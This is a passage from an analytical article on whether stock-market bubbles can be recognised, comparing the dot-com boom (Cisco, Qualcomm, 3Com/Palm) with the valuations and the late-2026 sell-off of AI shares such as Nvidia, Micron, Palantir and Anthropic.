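The clearest case of mispricing can be shown without a forecast. 3Com, a maker of networking equipment, owned Palm, which made pocket computers. On 2 March 2000, 3Com sold about 5% of Palm to the public and promised to give the rest to its own shareholders later that year. Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler studied the sale in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (2003).

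3Com's shareholders would receive about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share they owned. Palm closed its first day at $95.06, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $145 for the Palm shares alone. 3Com closed at $81.81. At those prices, investors valued the rest of 3Com, a working business with about $10 a share in cash, at minus $63 a share.

Investors who wanted Palm shares could have got them more cheaply by buying 3Com. Uncertainty about Palm's growth cannot explain the price gap, because that growth was equally uncertain whether they bought Palm directly or through 3Com. Pástor and Veronesi accept Lamont and Thaler's cases as examples of apparent irrationality. Traders could not easily close the gap because they needed to borrow Palm shares to do it, and 3Com owned nearly all of them.

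The case proves that a technology share could trade at an indefensible price in the month Cisco peaked, but it does not show that Cisco's did. The overpriced share was a new one with only 5% of its stock on the market, while the older, fully traded company was cheap by comparison.

### Hedge funds that rode the rise

Hedge funds are lightly regulated funds for wealthy investors and institutions. They can sell short, so they were the investors most likely to bet against high prices. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, examined the share holdings that 53 hedge fund managers reported to the SEC every quarter from 1998 to 2000. For each quarter they looked at the fifth of Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales. This group included Cisco, so their findings apply to large companies more directly than the evidence about lock-ups does.

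The managers' portfolios were weighted more heavily toward these shares than the market was, and the gap was widest in September 1999. The reports leave out short positions, but the funds' returns show that opposite bets had not cancelled the exposure. The managers also tended to sell individual shares before they fell. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings beat comparable shares by about 4.5% a quarter, but they had no such success in other industries.

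Brunnermeier and Nagel conclude that the funds knew prices were too high and stayed in to profit from the rise. That would be a bubble in the strict sense, in which people buy in order to resell. But skilled investors who thought the prices fair, and sold when they saw a company's prospects weaken, would have produced much the same trading record. The funds were too small to stop the rise alone. At the end of 1999 their reported holdings came to $50 billion, about 1% of the value of all Nasdaq companies.

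Betting against the rise was also risky, even for people who were right that prices would fall. Someone who sold Qualcomm short in mid-November 1999, at a pre-split price of $342.88, had by 29 December lost 92% of the amount sold. By August 2002, the same position would have gained about 72%, but few short sellers could have held it that long. Tiger Management, the large hedge fund manager with the smallest technology holdings, did not survive until the crash. For large companies like Cisco and Qualcomm, this risk explains better than a shortage of shares to borrow why short sellers did not bring prices down.

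From 1997 to March 2000, institutions bought more of the newly available technology shares than individuals did (Griffin, Harris and colleagues, 2011). Mutual funds and investment advisers put in the most money. After March 2000, institutions sold and individuals bought at a faster rate. Some of the funds and advisers may have believed the analysts' forecasts for Cisco, and others may have planned to sell before the rest did. Their motives don't appear in trading records, so we can't use those records to work out how much of Cisco's $555 billion market value was honest error and how much was a bubble.

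## Could a bubble have been recognised before it burst?

An investor who ran today's tests in March 1999 would have found clear signs of danger in technology shares, but about a year early. Software shares rose another 59% before they peaked. Economists have looked for warnings in the path of prices, in the record of earlier booms and in prices relative to profits. Only the last method was in use at the time. Researchers devised the others after the crash, when they already knew that a good test should detect this boom.

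### Prices that grow explosively

A share price normally behaves roughly like a random walk. The best guess for next month's price is this month's plus a little growth, and surprises neither fade nor compound. In a bubble the overpriced part has to keep growing, like the extra $30 in Alder's price, so rises should build on themselves. Phillips, Wu and Yu (2011), in *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq*, looked for this pattern with the equation

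y(t) = μ + δ × y(t − 1) + recent changes + error

Here y is the logarithm of the inflation-adjusted Nasdaq index, and μ is a constant. If δ is 1, the index is a random walk. If δ is even slightly above 1, growth is explosive. The researchers divided the estimated gap between δ and 1 by its standard error and compared the result with a threshold that a random walk would exceed only 5% of the time.

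This test can miss a bubble that has already burst. Over the whole period from February 1973 to June 2005, the Nasdaq's rise and fall partly cancelled out, and the index looked like a random walk. So the researchers estimated δ for the 39 months to April 1976, then added one month at a time and estimated it again, about 350 times in all. Each estimate used only prices available to investors by its final month.

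A test for explosive growth in Nasdaq prices stayed below its threshold for 19 years. It crossed the threshold in June 1995 and reached its highest value in February 2000, the month before the Nasdaq peaked. Nasdaq dividends never grew explosively. Starting the data in 1990 instead of 1973 did not change the June 1995 date.

When the alarm came in June 1995, the Nasdaq had not yet closed above 1,000, so it was lower than at the bottom of the crash, when it stood at 1,114. Somebody who sold in June 1995 and kept the money in Treasury bills, which are short-term government debt, would have been ahead of the index for only a few months around the bottom. The reading was still above the threshold in 1998, 1999 and March 2000, as it had been for years.

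The test was no better at dating the end of the bubble. With data starting in 1973, it dated the end of the explosive period to July 2001, when the Nasdaq had already lost about 60%. With data starting in 1990, the date was October 2000, when the index had lost about a third.

Phillips and colleagues recognised that explosive growth is also possible without a bubble. Suppose investors gradually lower the return they require from the version of Alder that grows at 3% a year, from 8% to 6%.

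| Required return | Value of an Alder share | Rise from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0% | $60.00 | – |
| 7.5% | $66.67 | 11.1% |
| 7.0% | $75.00 | 12.5% |
| 6.5% | $85.71 | 14.3% |
| 6.0% | $100.00 | 16.7% |

The price rises faster at every step, even though it always equals fundamental value. Comparing prices with dividends does not rule out such a rise, and dividends are a poor guide to the value of technology companies that paid none.

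The researchers' estimate of δ for the 1990s, 1.033 a month, also implies a smaller bubble than the crash suggests. If the Nasdaq was 10% too high in December 1996, overpricing that grew at that rate would have reached about 40% by March 2000. A return to fair value would then have been a fall of 29%, but the index fell 78%.

### Allowing for wilder prices

This test's threshold is based on the assumption that prices swing by about the same amount throughout, but technology shares go through volatile periods that can push a reading over the threshold without any explosive growth. Sarkar and Wells recalculated the thresholds using simulated prices whose volatility changes over time. Their reading is the number of days in the data multiplied by (δ − 1). After 1,000 trading days it has to exceed 0.69 to mark the start of an episode, so an estimated δ of 1.0007 is enough. The reading also has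 to stay above the threshold for two months.

They use a threshold five times higher to mark the end, because a price that has already exploded should give much higher readings than one that has not. This lets them date an ending sooner, but a mild episode could count as over almost as soon as it began. In simulations containing a bubble, the method found its start in 64% to 98% of cases, compared with 53% to 96% for the older method. Both did worst when the bubble began halfway through the data.

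| Index or share | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq | April 1995 | September 2000 |
| Tesla | June 2020 | March 2021 |
| Nvidia, maker of AI chips | January 2024 | August 2024 |
| TSMC, which manufactures chips for Nvidia and others | September 2025 | Still open when the data ended in 2026 |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | October 2025 | Still open |
| Micron, maker of memory chips | October 2025 | Still open |

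For the Nasdaq, the improved test gave its warning two months further from the peak than the older test did. It detected nothing unusual in the index between 2020 and 2026, so the recent explosive growth appears to have been confined to particular companies. For 2022–2026, the older test flagged 11 of the 12 large technology and chip companies in the study, and the improved test flagged six.

Nvidia's dates are less certain than they appear in the table, because elsewhere in the same article Sarkar and Wells date the episode from November 2023 to September 2024. Either way, no crash followed. Nvidia's shares reached $147 in November 2024, and by March 2026 the company was worth $4.49 trillion. Its profits had also been growing explosively, and a test that uses only prices cannot distinguish a bubble from a price rise driven by profits.

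The findings for Alphabet and TSMC are also uncertain. Over the whole of 2022–2026, the range of plausible values for δ included 1 for both companies, and only Micron's range lay entirely above 1. About one random walk in ten would also pass the threshold, so one of the 12 companies could be expected to test positive by chance. The method allows only one episode per share, so it could not have detected a second one at Nvidia.

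### What happened to other industries that doubled

An investor can also ask how similar booms ended. Of the 40 American industry booms that Greenwood and colleagues counted, 21 ended in a crash, a fall of at least 40% within two years. In an ordinary two-year period, an industry has a 14% chance of such a fall. The chance of a crash rises with the size of the boom:

| Minimum rise in two years, outright and relative to the market | Cases | Share that crashed | Share that gained another 40% over Treasury bills |
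|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 20% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 14% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 18% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 10% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 13% |

These counts include the dot-com crash itself, which nobody could have known about in 1999. Counting only the industries that had doubled before March 1999 leaves 31 cases, of which 14 (45%) crashed. On average, the 31 returned about 6% in total over the following two years, roughly five percentage points less than Treasury bills. So an investor who made this calculation in March 1999 would have found nearly even odds of losing 40% at some point, and no extra return for taking the risk.

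No technology industry met the condition in 1998. Four did between March 1999 and February 2000.

| Industry | Date it met the condition | Months until the peak | Further rise before the peak | Return over the two years after the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer software | March 1999 | 11 | 59% | −36% |
| Computer hardware | March 1999 | 17 | 113% | −32% |
| Electronic equipment | December 1999 | 3 | 31% | −56% |
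| Measuring and control equipment | February 2000 | 0 | 0% | −65% |

This warning was much better than the one in 1995. An investor who sold software shares in March 1999 and bought Treasury bills missed a 59% gain but was 47 percentage points ahead two years later. Hardware shares had returned 103% after the first year, however, so the seller would have looked foolish for most of that time.

Of 107 booms in 31 other countries, 53 ended in a crash, almost the same share as in America. The delay between meeting the condition and the peak varied even more than in America. German technology shares met the condition in March 1998, 23 months before their peak, and rose another 107% before then. In Switzerland the condition was met in the same month as the peak.

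### Which booms ended badly?

Greenwood and colleagues compared 11 features of the industries that crashed with the same features of those that did not.

| At the time the industry had doubled | Crashed | Did not crash |
|---|---|---|
| Gain during the second of the two years, as a share of the starting price | 123% | 91% |
| Change in volatility rank over the past year, out of 100 | Up 9 | Down 3 |
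| Companies that had gone public or increased their share count by at least 5% in the past year | 34% | 22% |
| Book value divided by market value | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Ten-year P/E of the whole American market | 25.5 | 19.1 |

The younger companies in an industry also tended to lead the rise before a crash. Heavy trading, which many accounts treat as a mark of a bubble, did not distinguish rises that ended in a crash from those that did not. Neither did sales growth, which was high in both. This matters for Cisco because investors took its growing sales as a sign that its price was safe.

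In March 1999, software looked likely to crash because 48% of its companies had recently gone public or issued a lot of new shares, well above the average for industries that later crashed.

With 11 features compared across only 40 cases, a few will appear to matter by luck. Six remained significant after a correction that tolerates some false findings, but only the acceleration in price clearly did under the strictest correction. The cases also overlap, since four of the 21 crashes belong to the dot-com bubble and four to the boom that ended in 1929. The foreign data give partly independent support, because high volatility, accelerating prices and a high market P/E were associated with crashes there too.

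Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, ran a better check using American industries from 1871 to 1938, a period that mostly predates the original data. They found 52 booms, after which prices were flat on average, as in the later period. In their data, crashes were more common after booms, but so were further booms.

The two studies therefore have different implications for investors. If a boom only makes prices more volatile in both directions, a cautious investor might hold fewer shares but has no reason to expect a loss. If it raises the chance of a crash without raising the chance of further large gains, as Greenwood and colleagues found, selling makes more sense. They also found that booming industries crashed more often than other industries with the same volatility. The findings differ partly because Goetzmann and colleagues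 measured how often large gains and losses followed a doubling of prices in 12 months, while Greenwood and colleagues used a doubling in 24 months.

In the American market as a whole, large rises have been followed by further large rises more often than by full reversals. Goetzmann and colleagues counted 394 months since 1792 in which share prices had risen at least 50% in three years. Within five years, prices had risen another 50% in 144 of those cases and had given back the whole gain in 50. After prices had doubled in three years, they doubled again in seven cases and gave back the whole gain in ten, but the periods overlap so much that these cases may come from only one or two historical events.

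### The ten-year P/E

A one-off event such as Alder's strike can distort a single year's profit and make a share look expensive or cheap. To reduce this distortion, Robert Shiller divides the price of the S&P 500 by its average annual profit over the past ten years, adjusted for inflation. Economists call this the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, or CAPE. Its long-run average is about 17, and its highest value before the 1990s was about 33, in September 1929.

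The next table shows the ratio, from Shiller's published series, and the S&P 500's yearly return over the following ten years, including dividends.

| Date | Ten-year P/E | Return per year over the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | 28 | 8.4% |
| January 1998 | 33 | 5.9% |
| January 1999 | 41 | −1.4% |
| March 2000 | 43 | −0.7% |
| January 2014 | 25 | 12.0% |

During the bubble, the American market's cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio was a good forecast of long-run returns. When it stood at 33 in January 1998, an investor could fairly have expected a disappointing decade, and when it stood at 41 a year later, a worse one. Buyers at both dates earned less over the next ten years than the market's usual return of about 10% a year.

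The ratio was a poor timing signal. It has been above its long-run average since the early 1990s, except briefly during the financial crisis of 2008–09. Even at the bottom of the dot-com crash it was above 20, so an investor who waited for an average ratio before buying back would have missed the recovery. The signal also failed in the last row of the table, where a ratio not far below that of January 1997 preceded an excellent decade. Profits grew quickly in those ten years, interest rates were low for most of them, and investors were paying a higher multiple at the end than at the start.

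The market's ten-year P/E also helps to judge industry booms. In the American cases studied by Greenwood and colleagues, each extra point on this ratio went with a return 2.5 percentage points lower on an industry's shares over the two years after they had doubled. The ratio did not reliably predict whether the industry would do worse than the rest of the market. A high ratio is therefore a warning about shares in general, and an investor who moved from software into other American shares in 1999 would have avoided only part of the risk.

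### Combining the tests

By March 1999 all the methods gave a warning at the same time.

| | 1998 | March 1999 | March 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive-price test on the Nasdaq | Above the threshold since 1995 | Above the threshold | Above the threshold, with the highest reading the month before |
| Industries that had doubled in two years | No technology industry | Software and hardware | Four technology industries |
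| Ten-year P/E of the S&P 500 | 33 in January | About 40 | 43 |

Waiting for every method to agree before calling a bubble would have avoided the false start of 1995 and still given a signal a year before the peak. But the rule relies heavily on hindsight, and one boom cannot show how often it would raise a false alarm.

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, propose a combination of this kind for AI. They would examine each part of the industry separately, from chips and data centres to AI models and the applications that use them, in five steps:

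1. Measure how much of a company's business really depends on AI, as opposed to how often it mentions AI.
2. Estimate fundamental value under several forecasts, and see how far the price exceeds it.
3. Run explosive-price tests, on ratios such as price to sales as well as on prices.
4. Measure hype, using news coverage, flows of money into funds and sales of new shares.
5. Check whether capital spending can pay for itself.

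The third step improves on testing prices alone, because rapid sales growth does not by itself make a price-to-sales ratio explode. It also includes a second price test, which fits a curve whose growth rate keeps increasing, with increasingly frequent oscillations, until a date when the trend should break. Wang and Chen warn that the result is sensitive to the period an analyst chooses and can be a false alarm.

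The fifth step is to compare yearly AI revenue with three costs: the price of the equipment spread over its useful life, the cost of running it, and the return that investors require. Take a $10 billion data centre that costs $1 billion a year to run and whose investors want a 10% annual return. It needs revenue of $4 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years, and $5.3 billion if it lasts three. A small difference in the assumed useful life can therefore determine whether the investment looks sound.

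Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts. They see the most danger in private companies that develop AI models, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. They see less danger in the big listed suppliers, which already have large revenues and high margins. But they think these suppliers' customers may be ordering chips twice during shortages, as Cisco's customers did with network equipment.

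Wang and Chen's claim that bubbles are concentrated in private companies and applications sounds plausible, but they did not test it. Their article only proposes the tests, and it lists the claim as a hypothesis before presenting it as a finding in the conclusion. They also give no rule for weighing the five steps when the results conflict, which is when an investor would most need one. The tests would be hardest to run on private companies, which publish little about their revenue or the terms of their funding. Wang and Chen acknowledge that a market can show signs of a bubble for years, and that growing profits can then bring valuations down without a crash.

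### The cost of acting early

Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked in a speech on 5 December 1996 how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed asset prices too high. Shiller had begun to warn about high share prices the same month. Phillips and colleagues later pointed out that their test would have supported Greenspan, since it had crossed its threshold 18 months before the speech.

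American share prices then doubled. The Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point in March 1997 and cut it in 1998. The table shows what each warning would have meant for somebody who held the Nasdaq index.

| Warning | Nasdaq at the time | Rise still to come before the peak | Level at the October 2002 low, compared with the time of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
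| Explosive-price test, June 1995 | About 930 | 440% | 19% higher |
| Greenspan's speech, December 1996 | About 1,300 | 290% | 14% lower |
| Software and hardware had doubled, March 1999 | About 2,460 | 105% | 55% lower |
| Peak, 10 March 2000 | 5,049 | – | 78% lower |

An investor who sold $1,000 of Nasdaq shares on the day of the speech and bought Treasury bills had about $1,180 at the peak, while one who kept the shares had about $3,880. At the end of 2000, when the index had fallen by half from its peak, the holder still had $1,900 and the seller had $1,240. The seller was ahead for a few weeks in 2001 and then for about a year from the middle of 2002, during which the holder's shares were worth as little as $860.

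Greenspan's warning was even more premature for the S&P 500. The index stood at 744 on the day of the speech and closed at 777 at the bottom of the crash in October 2002. It slipped below 744 at times in the first few months after the speech, but from May 1997 it did not close below that level until February 2009, during the global financial crisis.

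## Are AI shares as expensive as Cisco and Qualcomm were?

Most AI shares never came close to the price-to-earnings ratios of 2000. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, reached its record on 6 October 2026 at about 30 times its annual profit, while Cisco had peaked at 232 times. AI shares then fell sharply and became even cheaper relative to profits. Buyers in 2000 needed profits to grow enormously to justify the price, whereas the doubt in 2026 is whether already enormous profits will last.

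### The ratios on the same measure

Besides Nvidia, the table covers Micron, which makes memory chips; Broadcom, which designs networking and AI chips; and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software. The last two rows run from the peaks of 2000 to the lows of 2002. All the trailing ratios use reported earnings. Cisco's ratio of 34 at its 2002 low includes a loss in one of the four quarters. Using its annualized profits from the spring of 2002, the ratio was about 22.

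| Share | Trailing P/E, high | Trailing P/E, later | Forward P/E, high | Forward P/E, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (6 October and 4 December 2026) | about 30 | about 16 | 17 | about 9 |
| Micron (June and 20 November 2026) | – | – | 10 | 3.8 |
| Broadcom (June 2026) | – | – | 24 | – |
| Palantir (its highest ratio, and 22 November 2026) | – | – | about 250 | 62 |
| Cisco today (mid-2026 and 20 November 2026) | 33 | 25 | – | – |
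| S&P 500 (June 2026) | – | – | 21.5 | – |
| Cisco, 2000 and 2002 | 232 | about 34 | 144 | – |
| Qualcomm, 1999 and 2002 | 565 | 216 | 156 | – |

The June figures come from 金融界's *“这正是互联网泡沫破裂的方式！”分析师警告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the forecasts of Tom Essaye, founder of the American firm Sevens Report Research. The technology sector of the S&P 500, which includes Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, had a forward P/E of 23.0 in mid-2026, according to AskFuzz's *S&P 500 hits record high as FEMO drives market rally*. Siegel's figure for technology shares in the late 1990s was about 65. It was probably based on past profits, but a year of profit growth would not explain the difference.

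Palantir is the exception. Prior (2026), in *Palantir (NASDAQ: PLTR) Trades At A Quarter Of Its Peak Multiple*, put it at roughly 62 times forward earnings, so its peak was about 250 times, well above both Cisco and Qualcomm in 2000.

Cisco now has a higher P/E than Nvidia. Qualcomm's P/E fell from 285 at the end of 1999 to about 14, based on adjusted earnings, in September 2025. Its shares have risen and fallen back since then.

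Published ratios for Nvidia mix the two measures. *Blase?* (2026), a German market report, put the shares at 17 times profit on 5 October. South (2026), in *Is Nvidia the Next Cisco?*, put them at 13 times after the close on 20 November. The second ratio is about a quarter lower than the first, but the shares closed that day at $125.53, 48% below the year's high. That puts the high at about $241.

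The P/E of 17 must be a forward ratio, because it implies a profit of about $14 a share. Nvidia earned $2.70 a share in the quarter to 25 October, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), and four quarters at that rate would make only $10.80. The P/E of 13 must be a trailing ratio, because it implies a profit of $9.66 a share, which is less than $10.80 even though Nvidia was forecasting higher sales. Between the record and 20 November, the trailing P/E therefore fell from about 30 to 13 and the forward P/E from 17 to about 9.

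The December figures are also approximate. EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s Fiscal 2028 Earnings Multiple Drops to About 9.2 Times* (2026) used forecasts of $16.24 to $16.61 a share for the year to January 2028, which implies a price of about $150 on 4 December. That fiscal year starts almost two months after 4 December, so a P/E based on the next twelve months' earnings would be a little higher.

### What growth do these prices need?

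The required-growth formula works with forward ratios if the ending P/E of 20 is also a forward one. The next table assumes that a buyer wants a return of 10% a year for ten years and receives no dividends.

| Share | Forward P/E | Growth needed in profit per share, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir at its highest ratio | about 250 | 42% |
| Qualcomm, 30 December 1999 | 156 | 35% |
| Cisco, 27 March 2000 | 144 | 34% |
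| Palantir, 22 November 2026 | 62 | 23% |
| Nvidia, 5 October 2026 | 17 | 8% |
| Nvidia, 4 December 2026 | 9.2 | 2% |
| Micron, 20 November 2026 | 3.8 | −7% |

At its share price the day before its record, Nvidia needed its profit to grow by 8% a year from the level analysts expected for the following year. That rate is modest by the standards of 2000, but Nvidia is a very large company, valued at about $5.8 trillion at its record price. For buyers at that price to earn 10% a year, Nvidia's annual profit would have to reach about $760 billion by 2036, almost three times what it would earn in a year at its latest quarterly rate, whereas Cisco's adjusted profit had to multiply by 24.

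Palantir needs growth of 23% a year even after its share price has fallen. In Siegel's study of the Nifty Fifty, no share that started above 57 times earnings kept up with the market, and Palantir's trailing P/E is presumably higher than its forward P/E of 62. Palantir could still prove to be one of the rare companies Howard Marks describes, but its price leaves little room for disappointing results.

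Taken literally, the figure for Micron means that its profit could shrink by 7% a year for a decade and buyers would still earn 10% a year. That assumes its shares end the decade at 20 times earnings, which is rare for memory makers. If they ended at 10 times, its profit would have to stay flat for buyers to earn the same return. Investors paid so little in November because they expected its profit to fall by much more than that.

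### Anthropic's valuation

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest share sale on record. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and they rose 17% on the first day, giving the company a value of roughly $1.75 trillion, AP reported. Within a week the shares were below $83. By 4 December they were about 45% above the sale price, according to Fortune. That implies a value of about $2.2 trillion.

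Anthropic is too young for a P/E to be much use, so it is easier to work out how much profit its price requires. A buyer at $2.2 trillion who wants to earn 10% a year for ten years needs the company to be worth about $5.6 trillion in 2036. At 20 times earnings, that takes a profit of about $280 billion a year, slightly more than Nvidia would earn in a year at its latest quarterly rate. By the same calculation, Cisco at its $555 billion peak needed to be earning about $72 billion a year ten years later, and it fell far short.

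Only a small part of Anthropic was sold, too. The 980 million shares were about 5% of the company, much the same proportion as Palm sold in March 2000. A small number of eager buyers can therefore set the price, as they did for the internet companies that Ofek and Richardson studied. This makes the market value a less reliable estimate of what investors as a whole think Anthropic is worth, though it doesn't show that the company is overpriced. With so few shares available, a change of almost half in market value from one week to the next is unsurprising.

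### The sell-off of October to December 2026

Memory makers were the first AI shares to fall, while the rest of the market kept rising until October. Micron's price nearly quadrupled in the three months before its June peak and then more than halved, according to *一图看懂！AI暴跌VS互联网泡沫破裂* (潇湘, 2026), a Chinese comparison of the two crashes. The article also reports that many private investors in South Korea were buying chip shares with borrowed money near the peak.

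| Date in 2026 | Event | Nvidia, below its record | S&P 500, below its record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Nvidia and the S&P 500 reach records | – | – |
| 12 November | Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigns | – | – |
| 17 November | Nvidia reports revenue up 103% on the year | – | – |
| 20 November | Lowest close of the sell-off to date | 48% | More than 11% |
| 23 November | Nvidia reinstates Huang | about 31% | about 7% |
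| 1 December | Shares recover further | 34% | 5.3% |
| 4 December | AI shares fall again | about 38% | about 7% |

By 20 November, S&P 500 companies had lost roughly $8 trillion of the $70 trillion they were worth at the index's record high, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The stock market is still $5 trillion below its AI-fueled peak*. When Huang returned on 23 November, Nvidia rose 33% and the index rose about 5%, its best day since April 2025. The figures for 1 December are from the middle of the trading day and come from AP's *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026). On 4 December, the index fell 1.47% to close at 7,297.07 and Nvidia fell 7.81%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

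潇湘 compared the falls of seven technology companies that had been listed in both periods.

| Company | From the 2000 high to the end of that year | From the 2026 high to 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
| Seagate | 37% | 60% |

The two sets of falls are similar in size, but they left the shares at very different prices relative to profit. In the winter of 2000–01, after a fall of 58%, Cisco still traded at 56 times adjusted earnings. Nvidia was at 13 times reported earnings after a fall of 48%. The table does not show that most of the bubble-era companies fell much further in 2001 and 2002, after a recession had begun. In November 2026 American employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added, but unemployment was 4%, the lowest since January 2025.

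### One company's weight in the index

The ten largest American companies make up 40% of the S&P 500, and eight of them are technology companies. Nvidia alone was about 8% of the index at the record. Cisco was about 4% on 7 March 2000, when Siegel drew up his table.

Nvidia lost about $2.8 trillion in market value between 6 October and 20 November, roughly a third of the index's loss. It also accounted for about a third of the index's gain on 23 November and of its fall on 4 December. People who own an index fund to spread their risk had about $83 of every $1,000 in this one chipmaker at the record.

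The index can therefore fall on a day when most shares rise. On 4 December most shares outside technology rose, including those of homebuilders and retailers, according to AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026). Similarly, in 2000 shares in utilities and makers of household goods rose by more than 40% while the index fell. The concentration also affects other countries, because American shares now make up three-quarters of the value of all shares in developed markets, according to Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment company Apollo.

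### How much of the fall was about Nvidia?

Nvidia's Huang resigned amid questions over whether the company's advanced chips had reached China despite American export controls. On 20 November Reuters reported that the SEC was looking into Nvidia's accounting. On 4 December Nvidia's shares dropped after a report that it would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

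These troubles do not explain how the fall began. On 8 November, four days before Huang resigned, Nvidia already traded at 13 times expected earnings (Duprey, 2026, *Why Nvidia at 13 Times Expected Earnings Still Isn't Cheap*), down from 17 a month earlier. Unless forecasts had changed a lot, the price had dropped by about a quarter, roughly half of the total fall to 20 November.

Huang's return gives a second way to measure the effect. Nvidia's shares, which had lost about $116, regained about $41 and were still about 31% below their record that evening. So perhaps a third of the loss was due to who ran the company. Even this may be too high, since the whole market rallied that day and some of Nvidia's gain was part of that rally.

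Companies that had nothing to do with Huang also fell. Oracle, which has spent heavily on data centres, was down 60% from its high by 20 November and dropped to its lowest price in more than three years on 4 December. That day's news included reports that the annualised revenue of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter. A customer's slow sales are a reason to doubt that Nvidia's orders will keep growing, though not to doubt its accounts.

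Rising interest rates are the other common explanation for falling share prices. Investors put the chance of a quarter-point rise by the Federal Reserve at its meeting on 8–9 December at about 95%, and the American government was paying about 5% to borrow for ten years. Higher rates should push share prices down, but AI shares moved in the same direction as yields on both days for which the two can be compared. On 1 December strong economic reports pushed the ten-year yield up from 4.93% to 5.05%. Homebuilders fell, as one would expect, but Nvidia rose 2.5% and Broadcom 6.6%. On 4 December a weak jobs report pushed yields down, and traders cut the number of further rises they expected in 2027 from three to two, but technology shares still fell by more than 3.8%.

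Two days are not much evidence, and a steady rise in yields may have lowered share prices throughout the autumn. Higher rates should also hurt Palantir more than Nvidia or Micron, because more of Palantir's value depends on profits far in the future. But on the days when AI shares moved most, the news was about AI or Nvidia.

### Why a low ratio does not settle the matter

Alder Pumps looked cheap at 10 times earnings when its customers were oil drillers in a boom, but the buyer was paying 60 times its profit in a normal year. Memory makers have gone through this cycle many times. On 20 November Micron traded at 3.76 times its expected earnings, against a two-year average of 9.10, according to MarketWatch's *Micron and Sandisk stocks might look like bargains* (2026). Sandisk, another memory maker, traded at 3.04 times. Brendan Burke of the research company Futurum Group called such ratios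 "a warning label, not a bargain sign", because investors have learned to sell memory shares when profits are at their highest.

Andy Li of CreditSights, another research company, said that such shares tend to peak when their P/Es are very low and hit bottom when their P/Es are high, after profits have gone.

Micron's figures fit this account. Its forward P/E fell 62%, from about 10 in June to 3.76 in November, but its price had fallen only 51% from its peak. Analysts must therefore have raised their profit forecasts by about 30% or more as the price fell. Either investors were wrong to sell, or the forecasts reflected a boom that investors thought was about to end.

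Nvidia is less cyclical than Micron, but its P/E has the same weakness. At $150 a share, the ratio depends almost entirely on what level of profit a buyer considers normal.

| Nvidia's profit per share | Amount | P/E at $150 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the year to January 2028 | about $16.40 | 9 |
| Latest quarter, times four | $10.80 | 14 |
| Last four quarters | about $9.70 | 16 |
| Half of the last four quarters | about $4.80 | 31 |
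| Last four quarters, if profit margins fell to Cisco's level in 2000 | about $3.60 | 42 |
| Last four quarters, less 72% | about $2.70 | 56 |

The last row uses the fall in Cisco's adjusted profit per share after the spring of 2001, which raised a P/E of 21 to 76.

The row above it assumes no fall in sales. In its latest quarter Nvidia kept 56 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit, while Cisco's adjusted profit in fiscal 2000 was 21 cents per dollar. If competition brought Nvidia down to Cisco's margin on the same sales, its profit would fall by 63%. Nvidia has forecast a small decline in its gross margin, from 74.8% in the quarter to October to between 71% and 72% in the next one.

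None of this shows that Nvidia's profit will fall, but it does show that comparing a P/E of 9 or 16 directly with Cisco's 232 can't prove that Nvidia is safe. Cisco's price would have been too high even if nothing had gone wrong with its orders, while Nvidia's would be too high only if something went wrong.

### The market as a whole

The ten-year P/E makes the comparison with 2000 much less reassuring. It had reached 40.3 by 9 September 2026, the highest since late 1999, according to *Shiller CAPE Ratio* (Leger, 2026). Shiller's series gives 43 for March 2000. On 4 December the S&P 500 was still about 7% below its record, so the ratio was probably no lower than about 37.

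The index looks almost as expensive as in 2000 by its ten-year P/E because that measure uses average profits over the decade, and recent profits are far above that average. Its forward P/E was only about 21, compared with roughly 25 in March 2000. Comparing the two ratios suggests that the profit expected for the coming year is about 1.9 times the ten-year average, against about 1.7 times in March 2000. The ten-year P/E exaggerates how expensive shares are if profits stay at the new level, but investors have paid 40 times earnings if profits return to their average. Buyers of the whole index are making much the same bet as buyers of Nvidia, partly because Nvidia makes up so much of the index.

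Leger's model uses the ten-year P/E to forecast that the S&P 500 will return 1.3% a year over the next 16 years, before inflation. Ten-year American government bonds paid about 5% in early December. Leger does not treat the forecast as a prediction of a crash, because the ratio has been a poor predictor of returns over one to five years. The long-run forecast is also uncertain. The ratio was 25 in January 2014, and returns over the next decade were 12% a year.

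### Who thinks AI shares are in a bubble?

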